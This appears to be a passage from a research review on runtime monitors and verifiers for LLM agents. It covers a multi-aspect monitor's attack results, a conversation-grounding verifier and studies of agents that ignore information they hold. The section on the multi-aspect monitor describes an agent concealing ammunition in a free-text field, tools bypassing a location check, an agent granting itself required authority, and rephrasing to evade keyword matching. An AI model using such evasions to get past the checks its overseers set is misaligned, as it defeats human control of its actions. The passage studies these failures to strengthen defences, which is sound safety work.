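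A series of actions can break a rule even if each action looks harmless. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, give the example of an agent that plans medical evacuations. It obtains protected medical status for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, and then adds ammunition to the cargo, mentioning it only in a free-text field. To stop the flight, a monitor has to combine the route, the earlier grant of protected status and the free-text entry.

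Their system uses three monitors, one each for places, times and text. It tries each proposed tool call on a copy of its world model and lets the real call proceed only if the monitors' combined verdict allows it. The text monitor can report a suspected violation as "presumably violated", and the operator chooses whether to block such calls.

The researchers tested nine attacks. Each monitor alone let seven succeed, and the best pair let three succeed. All three together let one succeed, or none if the system also blocked suspected violations. They blocked none of nine harmless runs. Each check took about five microseconds. In 400 simulated missions with a simple planner that did not know the rules, the system reduced violations from 77% to zero. The share of missions that delivered their records fell from 100% to 85%. The rest were abandoned because the planner could not reach any permitted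 destination.

Kekatos and colleagues then attacked the system and found serious gaps. Three tools could bypass the location check and put a record in a forbidden place, and the agent could grant itself the authority a rule required. They fixed both problems, but the text monitor still searches only for a fixed list of words, so an attacker could evade it by rephrasing. The system also tracks where records go but not what people can infer from them. For example, it might stop a complaint from reaching an outsider but let through a meeting-room booking that reveals the complaint.

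### Checking what a reply rests on

The verifier that He and colleagues built comes closer to epistemic logic. It checks whether a language model's next reply in a conversation still has support. A second language model, the interpreter, classifies each utterance as one or more of eight operations, such as observing a fact, proposing a hypothesis, undermining it or revising it. The verifier records which earlier claims each claim depends on and whether each claim still stands. A reply is "grounded" if everything it depends on, directly or indirectly, still stands.

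The verifier's state includes a model of the situations the participants consider possible, and its operations come from dynamic epistemic logic. But the check uses only the recorded dependencies and each claim's status. It can therefore accept a false reply based on a false observation that nobody has withdrawn, even though K_a would not hold.

In question-answering tests, the verifier's record helped models when facts had changed. On questions that required combining several facts, some of which had since been replaced, five models answered 4% to 13% correctly with ordinary text retrieval and 64% to 74% with the record. In long open-ended conversations, the record raised the average score from 0.202 with retrieval to 0.249 on questions whose evidence had later changed, but made little difference when the evidence had not changed.

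When someone withdraws a claim, the verifier can find everything that depends on it in less than a microsecond, even after 2,000 turns. That figure excludes the time the interpreter takes, and the result can be wrong if the interpreter misreads the conversation. In a 13-turn test conversation, the best interpreter labelled 63% of the utterances exactly right.

None of these systems evaluates K_a.

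| System | What it checks | Knowledge or events |
|---|---|---|
| Causal Past Logic | what has reached the agent that decides | information received; a true guard implies knowledge about the past |
| Agent-C | the order and content of tool calls, and the data behind them | events |
| ProbGuard | the chance of reaching an unsafe state | states of the agent and its surroundings |
| Multi-aspect monitor | places, times and text | events and the state of the world |
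| Conversation verifier | whether the claims behind a reply still stand | recorded support |

### Information received and information used

The main objection to all checks on received information is that a language model may have a fact in its context and still not use it. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) measured this directly. One agent held a table of 1,024 yes-or-no entries, another knew which entry mattered, and a third, the reader, had to give that entry's value. All three used Qwen3.5-27B, and the test covered 25 cases.

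| What the reader received | Tokens allowed for reasoning | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| The whole table in compressed form, and the entry's number | 4,096 | 22 of 25 |
| The same | 32,768 | 25 of 25 |
| Only the entry that mattered | 4,096 | 25 of 25 |

The reader's context determined the entry in all 25 cases in every row, so the reader knew the answer by the definition of K_a. The three errors are therefore evidence against K_a as a description of what a language model will do, as well as against the simpler checks in this section. The experiment shows that such failures happen, but not how common they are, because the sample is small and more reasoning removed the errors.

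Less controlled studies suggest that these failures are common. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies recorded runs and finds 156 in which agents ignored evidence or failed to challenge weak reasoning, compared with 29 in which an agent failed to share information it had. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Silo-Bench*, ran 1,620 experiments in which each agent held part of the data. On the easiest tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 88% for partly correct answers but only 62% for fully correct ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents often gather enough information and then fail to combine it. Their evidence is less direct than Chu and Shen's, because a partly correct answer does not prove that an agent had everything it needed.

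An agent can also receive a message that lacks the information it needs. In an example from Chu and Shen, one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the shop delivered. If each reports only the probability that they match, both report 50% and neither learns anything. A guard should therefore test for the particular fact a decision needs, as the Committer's guard does, and not just for the arrival of a report.

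These checks can still rule out decisions made without the necessary information. If no pass for the current patch has reached the Committer, the guard is false and the merge does not happen, regardless of a language model's confidence. In ZipperGen, the guard also chooses the branch, so a language model does not have to detect a failed test. This works for conditions that a formula can express, but a language model may still be needed to judge whether a security report describes a serious problem. Engineers have to test that judgement separately, for example by giving the model all the evidence and comparing its answers with the correct ones.
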